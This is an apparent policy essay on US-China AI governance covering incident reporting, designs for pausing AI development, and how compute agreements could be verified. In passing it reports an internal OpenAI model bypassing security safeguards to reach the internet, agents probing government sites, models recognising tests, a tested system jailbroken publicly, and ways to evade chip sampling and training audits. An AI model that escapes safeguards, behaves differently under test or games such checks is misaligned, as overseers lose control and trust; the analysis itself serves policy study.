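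Hugging Face hosts models and data for developers worldwide, including Chinese ones, so an attack on it can affect people outside the United States. Under Triolo's trigger, which covers websites in either country, Washington would have had to warn Beijing even though American agents had attacked an American platform. A warning makes sense if tampered files could reach Chinese users, but American officials might resist telling a rival about every failure at home. A clause limited to platforms used in both countries would be easier to accept.

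If the same sequence had happened to a Chinese platform, then for a week after the attack ended Beijing would have had evidence of hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American company's systems, and Washington would have had no explanation. The most useful early message from Washington would have been that it didn't know yet and was looking into it. A government would have to trust the channel quite a lot to send that message.

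### When a warning brings punishment

The first weeks of COVID-19 showed that a binding duty and a short deadline do not guarantee a prompt warning. The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify the WHO once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency. They also let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

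Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but a team of scientists published the sequence only on 11 January, without official permission. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO could ask questions, but it could not enter Wuhan or penalise China for slow answers. Its power to use unofficial reports was still valuable, because without it the WHO might have waited even longer. An AI agreement could include a similar power by letting either government, or a company that had suffered an attack, ask about a suspected incident and get a reply within a day.

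Prompt reporting can also hurt the state that reports. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant, and their government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and dozens of countries followed, although the variant was already in Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants. Under the Regulations, states are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but they face no penalty for imposing them.

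China would have good reason to fear the same treatment over AI. Bessent has already called Chinese models dangerous, and a Chinese warning about an open-weight model would give Washington an argument for banning it. American companies might likewise expect Beijing to use their admissions against them. The two governments could promise not to use a timely warning as the sole ground for new sanctions or trade restrictions. Each could still restrict a model for other reasons, and would probably find them, so the promise would reduce the risk of giving a warning without removing it.

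### What Washington and Beijing have left open

Before the dialogue session they had set for 27 November, the US and China had published almost none of the details needed to make their incident channel work. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they had not defined "incident". According to Infocom (2026), they had also not named a starting date or listed the information each side would share. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked who would be at each end of the line and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

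Chinese commentators have asked for stricter rules than those in the September texts. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel could not remain a verbal agreement, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how soon and with what information, and on what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also proposed a shared scale of AI risks, because governments that define "major risk" differently will not warn each other about the same events.

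Consequences for failing to report an incident are the hardest of these issues for Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might see a penalty for failing to report as a step in that direction. The two governments could begin with a milder consequence by allowing a side that learns of an unreported incident to demand a written explanation within a fixed time.

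## What starts a pause, what does it stop, and what ends it?

Testing and reporting take time and require a state to give up some secrecy. A pause, which is a temporary stop to defined development activities, slows the state's progress and may make it fall behind its rivals. An agreement to pause has to specify what starts the pause (the trigger), which activities it covers (the scope) and what ends it (the exit). Rivals will find the exit hardest to agree on, because governments that stopped for different reasons will want to start again at different times.

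### Pauses that companies chose in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reported. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. It later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

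Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted first to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the pause did not follow an incident. Anthropic continued smaller research projects and said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

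*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. Anthropic alone decides when its models are safe enough to continue. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for investors, and it probably did postpone something, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

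A rival state could not rely on either pause, even if both companies were sincere, because each company decided for itself what would start the pause, what it would stop and what would end it, and could change those terms at any time.

### What starts a pause

The most direct trigger for a pause is a bad test result. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that a developer whose model fails an agreed evaluation should stop certain research and tell the other developers, who would then stop related work too. The developers would study the dangerous capability, put safeguards in place and resume when they met agreed safety thresholds. The Seoul pledge has a similar trigger, but each company promises to stop only its own work.

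A pause that applies to all developers protects those that test honestly. If only the company whose model failed had to pause, the company with the most thorough tests would tend to stop first and lose ground to the others. But a company or country far behind might welcome a failure, because it would stop the leader as well. Because models can recognise when they are being tested, a pass would never prove that a pause was unnecessary.

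*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on compute instead of tests. Superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues wanted licensing to begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, without waiting for a model to fail a test. It is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

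A fixed limit on compute slows progress but doesn't stop it, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If training became three times as efficient every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models, then after five years a run at the limit would match a run today that used 243 (3⁵) times as much compute.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger based on perplexity, which would also reflect better algorithms. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token in a text, which is the task it learns from. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics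 about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a "first limit" and on "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", as quoted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times). One condition for going beyond it could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026).

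Perplexity has a serious gap, because it measures only pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that GPT-5.2 did little better on OpenAI's own graph than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after that stage, especially in reasoning, and a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of it. Mowshowitz also quoted an employee of METR, which measures AI capabilities, who thought perplexity was still a much better basis for pacing than compute.

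According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged the gap and also that laboratories' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If a treaty used a common set of code, a developer could score badly on purpose by keeping code out of pre-training, then teach the model to program later.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, had noted that Pachocki's earlier version did not specify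 the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman did not supply these details either, but they said the first criteria should concern whether people can still monitor what models do.

Amodei's proposal of the same day has a simpler trigger. For the first 60 to 90 days after finishing training of a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to make the next generation more capable. He wants American law to require this wait, and a public agency to be able to extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

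### What a pause stops

Amodei's waiting period is narrow. A company could still sell the new model at once and use it for safety and security research. He aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement, and to give people time to study each model first.

The wait would matter most if AI made development much faster. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build a model and cannot start until it can use the previous one. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days. If AI later cuts the work to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 100 days, so the developer produces three or four generations a year instead of 36. In practice the delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with the older model during the wait. They might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted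 as a large jump. Somebody also has to decide whether an experiment serves safety or capability. Anthropic makes that decision itself in its 14-day trial, and Tech Trenches objected to this.

Scher and colleagues would stop far more. Besides limiting training, they would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing compute. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. This chip limit fits the training limits fairly well. If each chip carries out about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The research ban is much harder to define, since a paper on making models cheaper to run may also help someone train a stronger one.

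In October 2026 Fithian, Holliday and colleagues proposed building the limit into hardware, with chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. The idea is plausible because the two jobs place different demands on hardware. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a much smaller group of chips can run a finished model, whose weights don't change. A country with only run-only chips could use AI throughout its economy during a pause, but it could not end the pause quickly because it would first have to make or buy different chips.

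But the United States and China already own huge numbers of chips that can both train and run models, and somebody would have to collect or monitor them. Developers also improve models by letting them attempt problems many times and then training them on the successes. Chips that only run models could handle most of those attempts.

| Design | What starts it | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
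| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett) | A model fails an agreed evaluation | Related research by all participating developers | Developers meet agreed safety thresholds |
| Compute cap (Scher and colleagues) | The agreement takes effect | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly decades later |
| Capability tiers (Pachocki; Altman and Brockman) | A model reaches a limit based on perplexity and other measures | Progress beyond that limit | Adequate safeguards, starting with a milestone in monitoring |
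| Waiting period (Amodei) | A developer finishes a much more capable model | Use of the model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Chips that only run models (Fithian, Holliday and colleagues) | Such chips replace general ones | Large-scale training | Somebody makes or buys training chips |

### Why the exit is the hardest clause

Governments have tried to tie the end of a pause to a scientific finding before. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to allow hunting. The members couldn't agree on inspections. More fundamentally, some had wanted a pause until whale numbers recovered, while others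 opposed killing whales at all, so no count of whales could satisfy both. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how states could loosen a cap on training compute. He assumed that NATO's members and China had signed, that a few weaker AI powers had not, and that no signatory could switch off another's chips. He calls the condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition." He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

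The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Finke did not survey, came closer. It provided for certain sanctions to end after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The United States withdrew in 2018, before either could happen.

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in the following order. Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when developers have met the condition. Precedent means that something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

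Finke's ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He says that the more strongly governments believe in the danger, the less sovereignty, verifiability and precedent matter. These should therefore matter more to governments that are less worried, and Trump, for one, has played down the danger. So Washington and Beijing would probably prefer a fixed end date, which Finke rates low for accuracy but high for verifiability and precedent. He gives a high rating for accuracy only to progress in safety and preparedness.

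It is also hard to say what would count as enough progress. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted its cap after the first result would have done so too early.

Finke argues that the parties cannot write an accurate condition unless they agree on why they are pausing. That would be a problem for rivals, since the attraction of a process-based commitment is that each side can keep its own reasons.

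Finke is only partly right. Suppose Washington fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, and Beijing fears that a model will escape its operators. They can write a condition for each fear and raise the cap when developers have met both. Requiring both makes the pause longer. If developers have a one-in-three chance each year of meeting each condition, independently of the others, they will take three years on average to meet one, 4.2 years to meet two and about five years to meet three. Finke himself recommends a list of this kind, with conditions that cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.

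A list doesn't help if a party's real reason for pausing is its position relative to the other. If Washington paused to keep its lead and Beijing paused to catch up, Washington would want to resume while it was still ahead, and Beijing only once it had drawn level. They could not meet both conditions at once, and neither would admit to its own. They would instead argue about whether the safety conditions had been met, and their answers would depend on who was ahead. So the parties can have different reasons for a pause, as long as each side can get what it wants without defeating the other.

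Finke would postpone the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, for the parties to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end the agreement. He borrowed the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the ozone layer before accepting any binding limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would start with the limits and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

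The deadline would favour a government that wanted to resume, because that government could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to end. If the cap instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to lift it, a government that wanted to prolong the pause could do so by refusing to agree. Finke mentions that a subset of the signatories could decide, but any workable subset would include both the United States and China.

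He would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to act at about the time the outsider was ready. If the notice period were a year, the outsider could catch up while the signatories were still bound. Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

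Four months' notice makes less sense between the signatories. They would keep large data centres to run existing models, so a country that gave notice could prepare quietly and begin training the day the notice expired. Each would want a long warning from the other. A treaty could allow four months' notice when an outsider is close to the limit and require, say, a year in other cases, although the parties would have to agree on how close the outsider was.

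If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 relatively successful. That treaty limited battleships and aircraft carriers and let any party end it after 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended two years later, the earliest date it allowed. A state that feels permanently held in second place will look for a way out even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause.

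### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. It called on the other two to do the same and reserved the right to resume if they did not. The United States was about to start a large series of its own and dismissed the offer as propaganda.

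That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 posts on land and some ships could detect most tests. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a treaty would begin. He said he would renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and the two sides made progress on arms control. Britain made a similar offer.

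The American and Soviet governments then hurried to test as much as they could. The Soviet Union had resumed testing at the end of September because the United States and Britain hadn't stopped, and it tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after the negotiations had opened. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would not test for the time being. After that, none of the three countries tested for 34 months.

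The United States and the Soviet Union set different conditions for ending the pause. The Soviet government said in August 1959 that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower had tied the American suspension to inspection, and the talks on inspection went badly, partly because new American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts in Geneva had thought. In December 1959 he announced that the United States would consider itself free to test from the new year, but would give notice first. The United States continued to refrain from testing for the last twenty months of the pause, although it had not promised to.

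The scope of the pause was also unclear. In 1960 and 1961, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of safety experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Their government did not count these as nuclear tests.

France did not join the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government warned that French tests might force it to resume its own. In late August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, it announced that it would test again, blaming Western threats and the French programme. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty in about two months, including the largest in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing on 15 September. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said his country knew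 enough never to offer "an uninspected moratorium" again.

It is encouraging for AI that rivals can start a pause with parallel announcements, each for its own reasons, and that the pause can last for years. But the way the nuclear test pause ended is a warning against relying on advance notice. A state that has prepared in secret gains most by resuming suddenly, and a four-month notice clause would not have given Kennedy four months if Moscow had ignored it. France's role also supports Finke's concern about outsiders, though Moscow may have used the French tests mainly as an excuse.

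The governments' reasons mattered in the way Finke suggests. A ban that allowed underground tests could satisfy someone who wanted to end radioactive fallout, but not someone who wanted to stop the development of new weapons. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. In August 1963 the governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Once they had narrowed the scope, they no longer needed a condition for ending the ban, which has no end date.

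Finke thinks states could similarly agree to permanently forbid a dangerous AI capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, instead of limiting compute until the danger passes. They would have to agree on how to test for that capability, but not on when to resume.

### Who wants to slow down

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a general pause. Do Rosario reported that Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may lead to more pressure from Congress.

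Chinese leaders also compare AI safety measures to brakes, but they present them as a way to develop AI faster. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That August, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. A government with such plans might accept limits on training the most advanced models if it could keep deploying the ones it had. It would be much less willing to accept those limits while American export controls kept it behind.

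The developers have moved further than the governments. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Pachocki wrote in September that developers need powerful models to defend against other AI, but that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but both doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

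Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. The question is fair because the argument about authoritarian states applies only if they keep developing AI. Amodei also argues that AI can be built safely and that its benefits are too large to forgo, and those reasons would count against even a universal pause.

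He thinks America has enough of a lead to take precautions, and he supports bills to tighten controls on chips. This may justify an American slowdown, but Beijing has no reason to join one that depends on keeping China behind. Scher and colleagues, who want a far longer halt, estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another developer would catch up within a couple of years.

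David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation to its own advantage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company can be right about a danger even if it profits from the rule, but this suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI would rely on standards the laboratories agree among themselves, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that lets public authorities block training.

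### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a promise among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to train stronger models could count as such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled and promised not to conspire in this way. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. China's anti-monopoly law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with some exemptions.

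Those car makers were holding back something that would have protected the public, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect it. That aim might not make the pause legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Companies that agreed to pause because racing is unsafe would make a very similar argument.

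Alaga and Schuett recognised the problem and described four versions of their scheme. Companies could pause individually under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models failed its tests, or pause because the law required it. An agreement or a shared auditor carries the most antitrust risk. A company that decides for itself to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, faces much less.

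Governments can also give companies legal protection. The Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among American firms and gives those firms a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the White House Accord, in which the companies agreed to establish safety standards. But a voluntary accord does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. If Washington and Beijing instead agreed on a pause and each wrote it into law, the companies would only have to obey their own governments and would not need an agreement with each other.

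## Can each side check the other without exposing its own secrets?

A government that pauses AI development, or promises to test its models honestly, will want evidence that its rival is doing the same. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its promises. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any for AI. Their dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out. Inspections could supply the evidence, but an inspector looking for a breach will also see things that the host has good reason to hide.

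### When openness is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because checking compliance can reveal too much. Rivals who arm against each other could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply by negotiating, and a state can dispel fears that it will cheat by letting its rival inspect. But a rival who confirms that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

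In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. An agreement between them needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. The two states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites are good enough by themselves. Otherwise, they can make one only if inspections are safe for the host.

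The two requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that state B will stay honest only if A has at least a 60% chance of catching it cheating. The agreement is worth 10 to A. If A instead used what its inspectors learned to race ahead of B, it would get 4 + 8*t*, where *t* is the chance that the inspections catch cheating. A keeps the agreement as long as 4 + 8*t* is no more than 10, so *t* can be at most 75%, and any inspections with a 60% to 75% chance of catching cheating will work. If the inspections revealed twice as much, A would get 4 + 16*t* by racing, and *t* could be at most 37.5%. That is less than the 60% needed to keep B honest, so no level of inspection would work. If the inspections revealed half as much as in the first case, A would keep the agreement even if they were certain to catch cheating.

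In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if monitoring reveals nothing useful except whether each side is complying. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements is therefore about ways to check compliance while revealing less.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could count, but not their armies and air forces. France wanted inspections of those, and Britain refused because inspectors might have discovered its weaknesses. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed UN inspectors, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty to outsiders. Another article in War on the Rocks notes that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests left out underground tests, the only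 kind that required intrusive verification. Washington had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow, which suspected spying, had offered three. These cases show that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can wreck negotiations, but a few selected examples can't establish how often it does.

### A treaty without inspectors and a treaty with many

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed weapons under cover of civilian drug research and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed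 at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. Both objections arise because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspectors have to see a lot of legitimate work to learn little about compliance.

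START I, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two governments exchanged lists of where their missiles, launchers and bombers were, and told each other when these moved. Inspectors visited declared bases at short notice to compare the lists with what was there. American monitors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, around the clock. Each side could also ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-launcher garages so that satellites could count the launchers.

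Inspectors could look at the front end of a missile to check that it carried no more warheads than declared, but the host could cover the warheads first. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and learned little about the warheads' design.

Conditions were unusually good for START I because long-range missiles are large and have almost no civilian use, and the Cold War was ending. The inspections depended on both governments' continued consent. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a later treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

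A big data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile base, but the purpose of the work inside is hard to tell, as with a tank of bacteria, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argued that arms control is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are widespread in both the economy and the armed forces, a description that AI fits closely.

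### Which procedure suffers most

The trade-off is most dangerous for a pause. To prove that it is not training a forbidden model, a state has to account for the work of every large group of AI chips it owns. Some of these chips are in data centres that also serve banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies, so inspectors might come across secrets that have nothing to do with AI development. If the state exempted its military data centres, it could train the forbidden model there. A pause would also need better monitoring than the other procedures, because states would be more tempted to cheat when every month of secret training adds to their lead.

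Checking a commitment to test exposes fewer secrets. If each state tests its own models, its rival needs to know only that the tests took place and that the scores are genuine. The main secret at risk is the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The rival might be satisfied if a sealed computer reran some of the tests and released only the scores.

Incident reports reveal the least, because the sender decides what to write. But it is very hard to check whether a government has left an incident out. An inspector can't search for a break-in that nobody has noticed, and often the only independent evidence is in the victim's records.

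### Counting chips and finding data centres

Governments could begin by exchanging lists, as the START negotiators did. Each would declare the serial number, owner and location of its AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute suits this approach because only a few companies have large amounts. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, so each government could compare the other's list with the factories' production records. Chips already smuggled into China would be harder to check because their owners have strong reasons not to declare them.

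Inspectors could check the lists by visiting data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such visits could begin immediately but require physical access, and the alternative is to use chips that can prove their location remotely. A server at a known place would send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip could answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answered within two milliseconds would have to be within 300 kilometres of the server. But this works only if the chip has a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine, and replacing the chips that lack one would take years.

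Lists of data centres and their locations show how much a state could train, but not what it is training. A complete list would also help a rival's hackers or missile planners.

Each side could look for undeclared data centres from space, because the big ones need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined how well commercial images can track the construction and operation of data centres, since public information about them is often incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its public map covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered. Intelligence agencies have other sources and better cameras, but the cameras can't see inside buildings.

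A strict limit on compute is much harder to verify than a loose one, because it takes less hidden compute to break it. A thousand H100 chips need about 1.5 megawatts of power, roughly as much as a large hospital. If each carries out 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the previous section, they would take 23 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed, and more than six years to reach 10²⁶. Coe and Vaynman similarly argued that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less.

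### What the chips are doing

Chips exchange data constantly during large-scale training, so power use and network activity follow a different pattern than when a model is answering users' questions. Sensors could detect the difference without reading the data. This is only a rough test, because training in which a model mostly attempts problems looks like ordinary use, and an operator who knew what the sensors measured could try to imitate the permitted pattern.

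The run-only chips that Fithian, Holliday and colleagues proposed would make this easier. Inspectors would examine samples of the chips without needing to watch the work that ran on them, so they would learn much less about the owner's business. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the makers could also set up the chips to run only approved models. Neither country has such chips in large numbers yet.

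Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check on training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but can't be turned back into them. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its code, its data and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which declared run each fingerprint came from. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret run.

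Suppose a state has declared a million chips and is secretly training a model on 10,000 of them. Inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of the 10,000. But if a secret experiment uses only eight chips, a sample of 300 has about a 0.2% chance of including one of them, and inspectors would have to check about 312,000 chips for a 95% chance. Random sampling can therefore catch big training runs but not small experiments, and it can't find anything on chips the state never declared.

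The developer's records might be false, so inspectors would also have to repeat part of the training. They would start from one saved copy of the weights, use the declared code and data, and check whether they arrived at the next saved copy. If a run had a thousand such stretches and the developer had falsified 50, repeating 60 at random would uncover at least one false stretch about 95% of the time, using 6% of the run's computation. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so even an honest repetition gives slightly different weights. Inspectors would have to allow for these differences, and a dishonest developer might hide a change within that allowance.

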